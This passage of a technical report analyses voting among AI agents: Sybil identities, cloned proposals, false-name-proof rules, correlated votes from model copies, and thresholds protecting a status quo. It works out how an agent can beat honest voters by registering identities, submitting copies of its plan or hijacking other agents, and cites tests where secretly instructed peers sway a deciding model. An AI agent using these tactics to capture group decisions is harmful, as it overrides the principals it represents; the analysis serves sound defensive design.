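Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and instant runoff all elect plan A in the ten-agent vote because nine of the ten ballots put A first. If the agent that prefers B registers nine more identities and votes B > A with all ten, B wins by 10 to 9. In general, an agent with h opponents wins a majority vote with h + 1 identities.

Independence of clones can't prevent this, because a vote between two plans has no clone sets.

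Creating extra identities can take very little effort. Fortune reported in February 2026 that more than 1.6 million AI agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. One researcher said he had directed a single AI agent to register a million users. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats Moltbook as early evidence of fabricated identities, although one person can also run several agents for honest reasons.

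*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains why the problem is harder for agents than for people. Some systems use biometrics or social connections to check that each account belongs to a different human. An AI agent has no body to check, and its abilities can be duplicated at almost no cost. According to the paper, no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

### Copies and identities together

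An agent with several identities can also submit a proposal under each one. The calculations in this part are original to this report.

Suppose an agent has m identities, and each brings one vote and one version of B. The h honest voters rank A first and then the versions in order of quality:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| h | A > B₁ > B₂ > … > Bₘ |
| m | B₁ > B₂ > … > Bₘ > A |

Under the Borda count, A gets m points from each honest voter and none from the attacker, or hm in total. B₁ gets m − 1 points from each honest voter and m from each of the attacker's ballots, or h(m − 1) + m². The difference is m² − h, so B₁ beats A exactly when

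m² > h.

Therefore, 4 identities are enough to beat 9 honest voters, and 11 to beat 100. A clone-independent rule that follows the majority requires 10 and 101 identities, respectively.

The square appears because votes and versions multiply each other's effect. If the attacker has m votes and v versions of B, each of its ballots gives B₁ a lead of v points over A, and each of the h honest ballots gives A a lead of one point over B₁. B₁ wins when mv > h. If a group allows three identities per agent but doesn't limit proposals, an attacker with three votes and four versions of B can still beat nine honest votes, because 3 × 4 > 9.

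If the honest voters order the versions at random, B₁ gets only (m − 1)/2 points on average from each of them. It then beats A on average when

2m² > h(m + 1).

This takes six identities against nine voters and 51 against 100. Copies help much less here, because the attacker needs more than half as many votes as the honest voters have, however many versions there are.

#### Do the repairs help?

The attacker can still disable the repaired Borda count with one dishonest ballot. Against nine honest voters, three of its four identities can vote B₁ > B₂ > B₃ > B₄ > A, while the fourth votes B₁ > B₄ > B₂ > A > B₃. No clone sets remain, so the ordinary Borda count decides:

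| A | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | B₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | **43** | 29 | 15 | 6 |

A discount for similar options does better. Suppose the versions of B together get half the weight and share it equally. Adding versions then helps the attacker only up to a limit, but every extra vote still counts in full. The table shows how many identities the attacker needs if each casts one vote and submits one version of B.

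| Rule | Against 9 voters | Against 100 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, versions in order of quality | 4 | 11 |
| Repaired Borda count | 4 | 11 |
| Borda count with discounted copies | 5 | 35 |
| Borda count, versions in random order (on average) | 6 | 51 |
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle or instant runoff | 10 | 101 |

The clone-independent rules remove the extra power that copies give to each vote, which makes the attack about nine times as expensive against 100 voters.

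#### Taking over other agents

Reid and colleagues point out that an attacker can also compromise existing agents and make them vote its way. This is more efficient than registering new identities because each hijacked agent also leaves the other side. In the ten-agent vote, the agent that prefers B needs to hijack five others for a majority. If every agent it controls also submits a version of B, hijacking two is enough under the Borda count, since 3² is more than the seven remaining opponents. A check that each identity belongs to a different agent would not detect hijacking.

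#### Is the combined attack hard to plan?

In *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra modelled attackers who can add options and voters at the same time. They proved that for several voting rules, a program can quickly find the best combined attack. Their attacker picks extra voters from a list of people with fixed preferences. A Sybil attacker has more freedom because it can write each extra ballot itself.

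*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) reports that planning combined attacks is NP-hard under Ranked Pairs and, with one exception, under Schulze. As with copying options, NP-hardness describes the hardest cases. In a vote between two plans, the attacker only has to count its opponents and register one more identity than that.

### Rules under which extra votes never help

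A group could instead look for a voting rule that gives agents no reason to register extra identities. Two properties describe what such a rule should do:

- **False-name-proofness:** A voter never gets a better result by casting additional ballots under other identities, whatever those ballots say.
- **Participation:** A voter never gets a worse result by voting than by staying away.

Majority rule satisfies participation but is not false-name-proof. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one voter supports A, two support B, and A's supporter wins by creating two more identities.

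A rule that ignores the ballots and picks an option at random has both properties. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007; published as a conference paper in 2008) shows that a rule with both properties can do only slightly better if it treats all voters alike and all options alike. To see why when there are two options, A and B, let p(x, y) be A's chance of winning when x ballots favour A and y favour B.

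1. By participation, one more voter for A can't reduce A's chance, so p(x + 1, y) ≥ p(x, y).
2. By false-name-proofness, a voter who has already voted for A can't increase A's chance by voting again. If x is at least 1, then p(x + 1, y) ≤ p(x, y).
3. The two chances are therefore equal, so the number of votes for A makes no difference once there is at least one. The same is true for B.
4. It follows that p(100, 1) = p(1, 1). At one vote each, a rule that treats the options alike must give each a 50% chance.

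Even with a majority of 100 to 1, A therefore has no more than a 50% chance of winning. The votes can affect the result only when they are unanimous.

#### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer proved that, with more options, the neutral rules with both properties are exactly those of the following form. The designers fix a probability k between 0 and 1.

1. With probability k, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the ballots.
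2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random.
3. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If the voters disagree, a fair coin decides.

Setting k to 0 makes the most use of the ballots, but the result still depends mostly on chance. In the seven-agent example from the first section, A wins with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. C can win even though all seven agents rank B above it. If there are ten options and every voter ranks the same one first, that option wins only 20% of the time, because the pair the rule draws includes it a fifth of the time.

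These rules also fail badly against copied options. Suppose the ten-agent vote has A and v versions of B. The agents disagree about every comparison between A and a version of B, so A wins only if the rule draws it and it then wins the coin flip. The chance of this is

2/(v + 1) × 1/2 = 1/(v + 1).

Picking an option completely at random gives A the same chance for every value of k. But adding nine copies of B lowers that chance from 50% to 9%. Every neutral rule that satisfies false-name-proofness and participation has this weakness.

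The lottery that draws one ballot and elects its first choice has the opposite weakness. Copies of B don't reduce A's chance of winning, because nine of the ten voters still rank A first. But Conitzer and Yokoo point out that an agent can register more identities to raise the chance that the lottery draws one of its ballots. The table shows A's chance of winning under each lottery.

| Attack by the tenth agent | Draw one ballot | Draw two options, require unanimity |
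|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| Nine worse copies of B | 90% | 9% |
| Nine extra identities | 47% | 50% |
| Both | 47% | 9% |

Each lottery is completely unaffected by one of the attacks and gives no protection against the other.

### Can a rule without lotteries do better?

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, studied rules that always choose a single winner without using chance. Their version of false-name-proofness is weaker than Conitzer's, since it requires only that a voter not gain by repeating the same ballot. A voter might still gain by casting different ones.

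This weaker requirement is easy to meet on its own, for example by counting each distinct ranking once, no matter how many voters submit it. But such a rule gives little protection. Suppose it elects the option with the most first places, and nine agents vote A > B > C, so their ballots count as one. An attacker gains nothing by repeating B > A > C, but if it also votes B > C > A, B wins with two first places to A's one.

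#### Why the two properties imply anonymity

Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that even this weaker property, together with participation, forces a rule to treat all voters alike. The proof starts with a voter and a newcomer who have the same ranking:

1. Because of false-name-proofness, the result without the newcomer is at least as good for both of them as the result with the newcomer.
2. Because of participation, the result with the newcomer is at least as good as the result without.
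3. Rankings have no ties, so the two results must be the same. A second copy of a ballot never changes anything.
4. The newcomer can therefore join without changing the result. The original voter can then leave without changing it, because the newcomer's ballot is still there.

The rule thus depends on which ballots are present, not on who cast them, which is a problem for a group that wants to give long-standing or trusted agents more influence. A rule that elects the first choice of the voter with the lowest identity number does depend on who votes. It satisfies participation, but an agent can gain by registering an identity with a lower number.

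#### Why no such rule can treat all options alike

The second result is that no rule of this kind can also be neutral if voters may hold any ranking. In the cycle from the first section, three agents vote A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Suppose A wins. If every agent now replaces A with B, B with C and C with A, a neutral rule must elect B. But these are the same three ballots cast by different agents, so an anonymous rule must elect A again. The same contradiction arises if B or C wins. A longer cycle works for any larger number of options.

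Conitzer's theorem already ruled out neutral rules without lotteries under the stronger form of false-name-proofness. The 2025 result shows that the conflict remains even if an agent can only cheat by submitting the same ballot repeatedly.

The stronger form is more restrictive even for rules that favour some options. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite Bu's proof that any rule satisfying it is anonymous and gives voters no reason to misreport their rankings. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a rule without lotteries can have both properties only if at most two options can ever win.

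### Favouring a default option

A group can avoid the conflict by giving up equal treatment of the options. For example, it could keep its current plan unless every ballot ranks the new plan higher. One opposing vote then has the same effect as a thousand, so nobody gains from extra identities. However, any agent can block any change. This may be acceptable for a step such as deleting a database, where a wrong decision is worse than a delay, but it would make most routine decisions impossible.

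The opposite default would adopt a new plan if at least one voter prefers it. This also removes the reason to register extra identities, but it lets a single agent impose its plan on everyone else.

With three or more possible winners, a rule based on a fixed priority list can protect against repeated ballots. It elects the highest option on the list that at least one voter ranks first. An attacker can still gain by casting different ballots under different identities. If its favourite is low on the list and going to lose, it can use a second identity to vote for a higher option that it prefers to the expected winner. The list also strongly influences the result, because the option at the top needs only one supporter to win. If the list follows the order of submission, later copies rank below the original, but the first agent to submit a plan can always make that plan win.

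### Restricting the preferences

When agents vote on a number, such as a spending limit, each may have an ideal amount and prefer amounts closer to it. Economists call these preferences single-peaked. The usual rule is to choose the median of the ideal amounts, but an agent can move the median by adding identities. If nine agents want to spend $100 and one wants to spend $20, the median is $100. If the tenth agent adds nine identities that also vote for $20, the median falls to $20.

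*False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) cites a complete description of the efficient, false-name-proof rules for such preferences on a line. One such rule uses a default amount, say $50. If some agents want less than $50 and others want more, the result is $50. Otherwise, the result is the agents' ideal amount closest to $50. An extra ballot can only pull the result towards the default or leave it unchanged, and neither helps the voter who casts it. In the example, the limit is $50 with or without the extra identities. But the limit would also be $50 if a thousand agents wanted $100 and one wanted $20.

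A group may also choose several items at once, such as which changes to make to a piece of software. Preferences are separable if an agent that likes a change always wants to include it, whatever else the group chooses. For such preferences, Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite earlier work that identified the rules that can produce any set of changes, resist repeated ballots and give voters no reason to lie. Under these rules, each change needs either a single vote or the support of every voter.

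Separability is a strong assumption. Two changes might each be useful alone but break the software together. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that if agents may have any preferences over sets of changes, no rule can satisfy all of the following:

- It resists repeated ballots and satisfies participation.
- It treats all changes alike.
- It uses only each voter's favourite set.
- It allows every set to win.

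Restricting preferences doesn't help when the choice is between two plans. A voter can prefer only one or the other, so there is nothing to restrict, and the coin-flip argument applies in full. The rules for numbers and sets avoid that argument by using a default, which is either a fixed amount or a presumption for or against each change.

### Making extra votes expensive

The coin-flip argument also assumes that extra identities are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Wagman and Conitzer worked out how much a cost can help. In their model, each voter gets one free vote and pays c for every additional one. The cost is a fraction of what winning instead of losing is worth to the voter, so c = 0.05 means that an extra vote costs 5% of that value.

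Under majority rule, one vote can change a tie into a certain win, which raises the voter's chance from 50% to 100%. This is worthwhile whenever c is below 0.5. The solution is to make the chance of winning rise gradually, so that no single vote adds more than c. If A has x votes, B has y and A is ahead, A wins with probability

min(1, 1/2 + c(x − y)).

If all the votes favour one option, it wins with certainty. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral rule with participation and false-name-proofness gives the majority's choice a higher chance of winning at any vote count, because a tie must give each option a 50% chance and each vote beyond a tie can add at most c.

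The majority's choice is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2c) votes. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the chance that the rule elects the majority's choice approaches 100%. Small groups of agents don't get this benefit. If winning is worth $1,000 to an agent and an identity costs $1, then c is 0.001, and a win is guaranteed only with a lead of at least 500 votes. If A led nine votes to one, it would win 50.8% of the time.

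The designers also have to know how much an extra identity costs. Suppose they assume that c is 0.05 when the real cost is 0.001. In the nine-to-one vote, B's supporter can then raise B's chance of winning from 10% to 100% by adding 18 identities, at a total cost of 0.018. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extended the analysis to arbitrary costs.

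Their 2008 example of a source of such costs was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve but that is difficult for computers. That would not work for a group whose legitimate voters are programs, so the group would need another cost, such as a fee or a deposit.

#### When supporters share the cost

Agents with the same goal can share the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. If both supporters of A buy one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15.

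To prevent this, an additional vote for an option that already has k supporters may add no more than c/k, because that is each supporter's share of the cost. When both options have votes and A is ahead, the best rule of this kind elects A with probability

min(1, 1/2 + c/y + c/(y + 1) + … + c/(x − 1)).

These steps shrink as the group grows, so a large majority gains little from its size. The table shows the chance that the majority's choice wins, with and without protection against sharing.

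| Cost of an extra vote | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1, sharing-proof | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40, sharing-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 53% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 64% | 100% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 77% | 100% | 54% |

Adding voters doesn't solve the problem either. Wagman and Conitzer proved that when c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of a very large population supports A, the sharing-proof rule elects the minority's choice at least 40% of the time.

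#### Copies under a costly vote

Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule for three options, assuming that voters care only about their favourite and that every option gets at least one vote. For four or more options, they gave only an upper limit on the plurality winner's chance and a method for computing a rule case by case. None of these rules uses full rankings.

The three-option rule shows that a cost on votes doesn't stop an agent from gaining by copying an option. With c = 0.05, A wins a nine-to-one vote against B 90% of the time. Suppose B's supporter now submits a copy of B and buys one extra identity to vote for it. The three-option rule gives A a 73% chance and each version of B a 13% chance. The chance that some version of B wins has risen from 10% to 27%, at a cost of 0.05 for the extra vote. This is possible because the rule is false-name-proof only when the list of options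 is fixed, and the copy adds an option.

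## Do many copies of one model count as many opinions?

Votes that agree may all depend on one model's judgement or one document, even when no agent has deceived the others by registering extra identities. An orchestrator, the program that assigns work in a multi-agent system, may ask twenty instances of one model the same question and follow the majority. Several agents may also read the same document and agree about it.

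### Why independent votes add accuracy

The usual argument for asking more voters is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each voter picks it with the same probability p, above 1/2, independently of the others. Adding voters while keeping their number odd makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. This happens because, with many voters, the share who are correct settles near p, which is more than half.

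When votes are independent and equally reliable, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin. If each of 14 voters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average. But *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that a majority of 8 to 6 is right only 84.5% of the time. Two voters who agree are just as likely to be right.

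The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Secret ballots therefore don't make votes independent in this sense, especially when the voters are instances of one model, which share almost everything.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on misleading ones, and a fifth of all questions are misleading. A single answer is then right 76% of the time. The table shows how often a majority is right.

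| Number of votes | Independent voters, each right 76% of the time | Instances of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 80.5% |
| 9 | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Adding votes from instances of the same model raises accuracy by a few points at first. After five votes, accuracy falls slightly, because a majority vote among more instances is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

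*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains that separate samples from a model are independent for any one fixed prompt but correlated across a population of prompts. More samples therefore show which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is right. Human jurors who share the same evidence face a similar limit, which Dietrich and List analysed two decades ago in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If that evidence is misleading, even competent jurors will reach the same wrong verdict.

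### The effective number of votes

A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between any two votes. The average of n votes has variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + r(n − 1)).

The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + r(n − 1)),

which is the effective number of votes. However large n becomes, m stays below 1/r.

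| Correlation r | 3 votes | 9 votes | 100 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The third row uses a correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a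 wrong answer.

The effective number describes how stable the average is but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. Still, other measurements also suggest that different models' errors are not independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

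These panels used different models, so copies of one model should normally do worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. Errors are also more correlated between accurate models, so a panel of better models won't necessarily be more independent.

#### One vote per family

A group can limit the weight of copies by having each family of models vote internally and then giving each family one vote, as *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes for models that interpret images. Suppose nine instances of one model always agree, two other models vote separately, and each of the three models is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The nine instances always win an ordinary vote, so the group is right 70% of the time. Giving each model one vote raises this to 78.4%.

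Giving each model family one vote works well only if the families make different mistakes. With seven families and a correlation of 0.391 between them, the group would have only 2.1 effective votes. If the families are equally large, one vote per family is no better than an ordinary vote.

### Can a group tell from the reports that they share a source?

Agents often exchange written reports rather than votes, and the same problem arises. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

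Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines when a further report adds nothing. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports that the group already has and Z a new one. Then Z is an "epistemic Sybil" if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the information that Z gives about Θ to someone who already knows R. If it is zero, reading Z should not change that person's estimate of Θ. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded, and it covers honest summaries as well as deliberate copies. A paraphrase can add information if the model that writes it uses its own knowledge to correct the original.

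#### Why the text is not enough

Bara proved that a group can't always recognise such a report from its content. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, each report about it is right with probability 0.7, and there are two reports that the statement is true.

1. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the statement is true remains 0.7.
2. If the reports are independent, the probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845.
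3. The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that sees only the reports must give the same estimate.
4. That estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases.

A group that knows how common copying is could choose an estimate between 0.7 and 0.845 that is right on average. But that estimate would still be wrong in the individual case, and an attacker could change how common copying is.

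#### What repeated readings add

Counting all reports from one source as a single report can also be a mistake, because each reader may catch something that others missed. In Bara's model, a source differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds an error with variance ν². If the readers' errors are independent, the average of m readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m.

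Taking more readings averages out the readers' errors but not the source's. The effective-number formula is exact in this model, with r = σ²/(σ² + ν²), where σ² is the variance of the source's error and ν² is the variance of each reader's error. If the readers' errors have a correlation of γ, as they might when all readers run on the same model, r rises to (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²).

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a small Claude model. The model read memos about a fictional company and estimated its quarterly revenue from three figures. Each memo contained an error, so even a perfect reader would have been somewhat wrong. On separate calibration data, σ² was about 2,519, ν² about 5,108 and γ 0.719. By the formula, 32 readings of one memo count as 2.8 independent reports if the reading errors are independent, but only 1.2 with the measured correlation γ.

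In the first experiment, a program combined the estimates and computed a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When it treated all reports as independent, the range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases with one report but only 26.3% with 32 reports from the same memo. The extra reports made the range much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. With a program that allowed for the shared memo, the range contained the true revenue in 85% to 94% of cases. Also allowing for correlated reading errors raised this to between 94.0% and 95.3%, although Bara added this correction only after seeing that the simpler one fell short.

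The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and changed the number of memos. With one memo, the program that assumed independence was right in 40.0% of cases. With 16 memos, its assumption was true, and both it and the program that tracked sources were right in 92.7% of cases. The lower accuracy with one memo was therefore due to the shared source, not the number of reports.

#### Rewording and true ancestry

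A third experiment tested whether a program could find shared sources by comparing texts. In each of 200 cases, four reports came from either one memo or four. A separate program then replaced the explanations with similarly or dissimilarly worded ones and left the estimates unchanged. The experiment then used a grouping method based on text embeddings to infer the number of sources.

Changing the wording moved the average number of groups by 1.425. Raising the true number of sources from one to four moved it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara also tried every possible similarity cut-off. Each one either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the dissimilarly worded pairs from the same memo.

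The wording came from fixed templates designed to mislead the method, so these error rates are weak evidence about ordinary reports. All the documents were synthetic, and the main results come from one small model and one type of task. But the experiment does show a weakness that similarity weights for options would share if a group applied them to evidence, which is that they would discount independent witnesses who happen to use the same words.

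Copies of real text can also be hard to trace. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Their detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals, but when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites.

A record of where each report came from would help more, but Bara points out that separate documents can depend on an unrecorded common source, and that agents have a reason to hide what they copied if independent evidence counts for more.

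### Do AI judges discount copies when they know about them?

Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
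| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models counted reprints as confirmation despite the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but then accepted too few claims. Three copies of a report should count as one, so it should still have accepted 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. The effect didn't grow steadily with the number of copies. With ten reprints, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%.

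Newer models can discount correlated reports almost perfectly if they are told how reliable and how correlated the reports are. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models this information along with three reports from each of two sources. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the three reports were certain to be identical, Haiku still counted them as 2.91 independent reports.

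Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source only once. It improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports' errors were independent. With independent errors, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they discarded useful evidence and moved away from the correct answer. Real groups rarely know how correlated the errors are, so they still need to find out where reports came from, even if a strong model can account for a known correlation.

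Knowing that two reports share a source doesn't always stop a model from double-counting them either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that could identify two medical reports as coming from the same trial but still treated the second as independent support.

### When one agent decides after reading the others

In some groups, one agent reads the others' opinions and decides, so no voting rule limits the influence of repeated views. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests how many opposing peers it takes to sway such an agent.

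In each trial, five peers gave an answer and a one-sentence reason. Zero to five of them had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The deciding agent saw the question and all five opinions in random order, and in the main experiment it ran on the same model as its peers. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right in three of the tests. In the last column, the reasoning model o4-mini decided after reading opposing opinions from GPT-4o.

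| Opposing peers | GPT-4o, science and maths | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about race | o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

The ambiguous questions test for social stereotypes, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. GPT-4o answered them almost perfectly until the opposing peers became a majority. Honest copies could also help GPT-4o, which was right on 46.8% of the science and maths questions alone and 53.8% with five honest peers.

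A simple majority vote would have been wrong whenever three or more peers argued for the wrong answer. The deciding agent often did better, so it wasn't just counting opinions. But its instructions were to answer based on the other agents' responses, which probably made it defer more than it otherwise would. The experiment also replaced honest peers with opposing ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of more opposition from that of less support. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at resisting opposing peers.

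Peers from the same model family were sometimes especially persuasive. With three opposing peers, an agent running on Qwen2.5 14B got 31.3% of the difficult exam questions right when the peers ran on the same model and 35.1% when they ran on GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they already find it plausible, and a copy is likely to find the same wrong answers plausible.

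### Estimating facts and representing people

Whether ten copies should have ten votes depends on the purpose of the vote. Jury theorems assume that the group is trying to find the one correct answer. A vote can also divide power among principals, the people or organisations that the agents represent. In that case there may be no correct answer, and what matters is whom each agent represents.

| Group of agents | Value as evidence about a fact | Votes when dividing power equally among principals |
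|---|---|---|
| Ten instances of one model, one principal | Little more than one opinion | 1 |
| Ten instances of one model, ten principals | Little more than one opinion, unless they have different evidence | 10 |
| Ten different models, one principal | Perhaps two or three opinions | 1 |

Using the wrong count can give people too little or too much voting power. If ten people choose the same popular model to represent them, a discount for correlated votes would take away most of their say. If a company runs ten different models, their diversity is useful for checking a fact but doesn't entitle the company to ten votes on how to share a budget.

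Many decisions involve both facts and competing interests. When a group plans to move a database, the risk of losing data is a factual question, while the timing affects people who want different things. The group could first estimate the risk, giving less weight to agreement among agents that share a model or sources, and then let each principal cast one vote on the plan.

A shared model can still distort the second vote by misrepresenting many principals in the same way. For example, position bias could tilt all ten ballots towards the same plan even though the ten people want different things. Giving those ballots less weight would not correct this. The group could instead shuffle the order of the plans for each agent and let the principals check their ballots.

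## How do Sybil-resistant designs limit extra identities, and how do they compare with clone-robust rules?

A group can give each principal one vote only if it can tell which agents belong to the same principal. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that an open network can't do this reliably without a trusted authority. A computer on such a network sees only the identities of the others, such as their cryptographic keys, and one machine can generate any number of keys.

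Douceur examined two ways to limit extra identities without an authority. One is to test each newcomer's resources, for example with a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest legitimate member, so an attacker with 100 times that member's computing power can pass as 100 members. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, a single machine could solve a one-minute puzzle repeatedly under new names and create 1,440 identities a day. A test of storage space can continue over time, because the network can keep checking that each identity still holds the data it received, but the data would fill most of every honest member's storage.

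The other way is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If q members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker that gets q identities accepted can admit as many others as it wants.

Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. A network that identifies machines by their internet addresses, for example, depends on the organisation that allocates the addresses. A company that runs all the agents in a vote is its own authority and can count them. The problem arises when agents from several organisations vote together, and it is worst on the open internet, where, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents have no central governing authority.

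### What should "one agent, one vote" count?

Even a trusted authority has to decide what counts as one agent. A program can start a second instance of an agent in seconds, with the same model, instructions and memory. The group could give a vote to each instance, to each operator (the company or person that runs the agents) or to each human principal.

| One vote for each | What the group must check | How an attacker can get more votes |
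|---|---|---|
| Instance | That each vote comes from a separate running program | Start more instances |
| Operator | Who runs each agent | Register more companies |
| Human principal | Whom each agent represents, and that this is a real person with no other vote | Buy or borrow other people's credentials |

Counting instances gives almost no protection. Counting operators makes extra votes harder to get, but ten people who use the same hosted service might have to share one vote. Counting principals fits a vote that divides power among people, but it requires the most checking.

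*Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a uniqueness test for agents might use model fingerprints, operator statements or financial deposits. Fingerprints seem the least suitable for dividing power because, like a discount for correlated votes, they would penalise people who chose the same popular model. An attacker could also avoid the limit by running several models.

### Protecting the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some Sybils will get past any check. They limit the damage by requiring more than a simple majority to change the status quo, meaning the plan or rule already in force. Their approach aims for two properties:

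- **Safety:** Sybils can't change the status quo unless a majority of the honest voters also wants the change.
- **Liveness:** Honest voters can change the status quo if enough of them agree, however the Sybils vote.

Suppose 100 identities vote on one proposal, and 20 of them are Sybils. Under a simple majority, the Sybils could pass the proposal with the help of only 31 of the 80 honest voters. The safe threshold follows from the worst case:

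1. All 20 Sybils vote for the proposal.
2. Forty of the 80 honest voters also vote for it, which is one short of a majority.
3. The proposal must therefore fail with 60 votes, but it can pass with 61.

If σ is the share of Sybils, a proposal needs more than σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes. If 20 of 100 voters are Sybils, this threshold is 60%, so 61 of the 80 honest voters can pass a proposal even when every Sybil opposes it.

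| Share of Sybils | Votes needed for a change | Honest support needed if all Sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| 1/3 or more | more than 2/3 | impossible |

When Sybils hold one third of the votes, the threshold reaches two thirds of all votes. This equals the honest voters' share, so they can't exceed it even if they all agree. The Sybils can then block every change, though they still can't force one.

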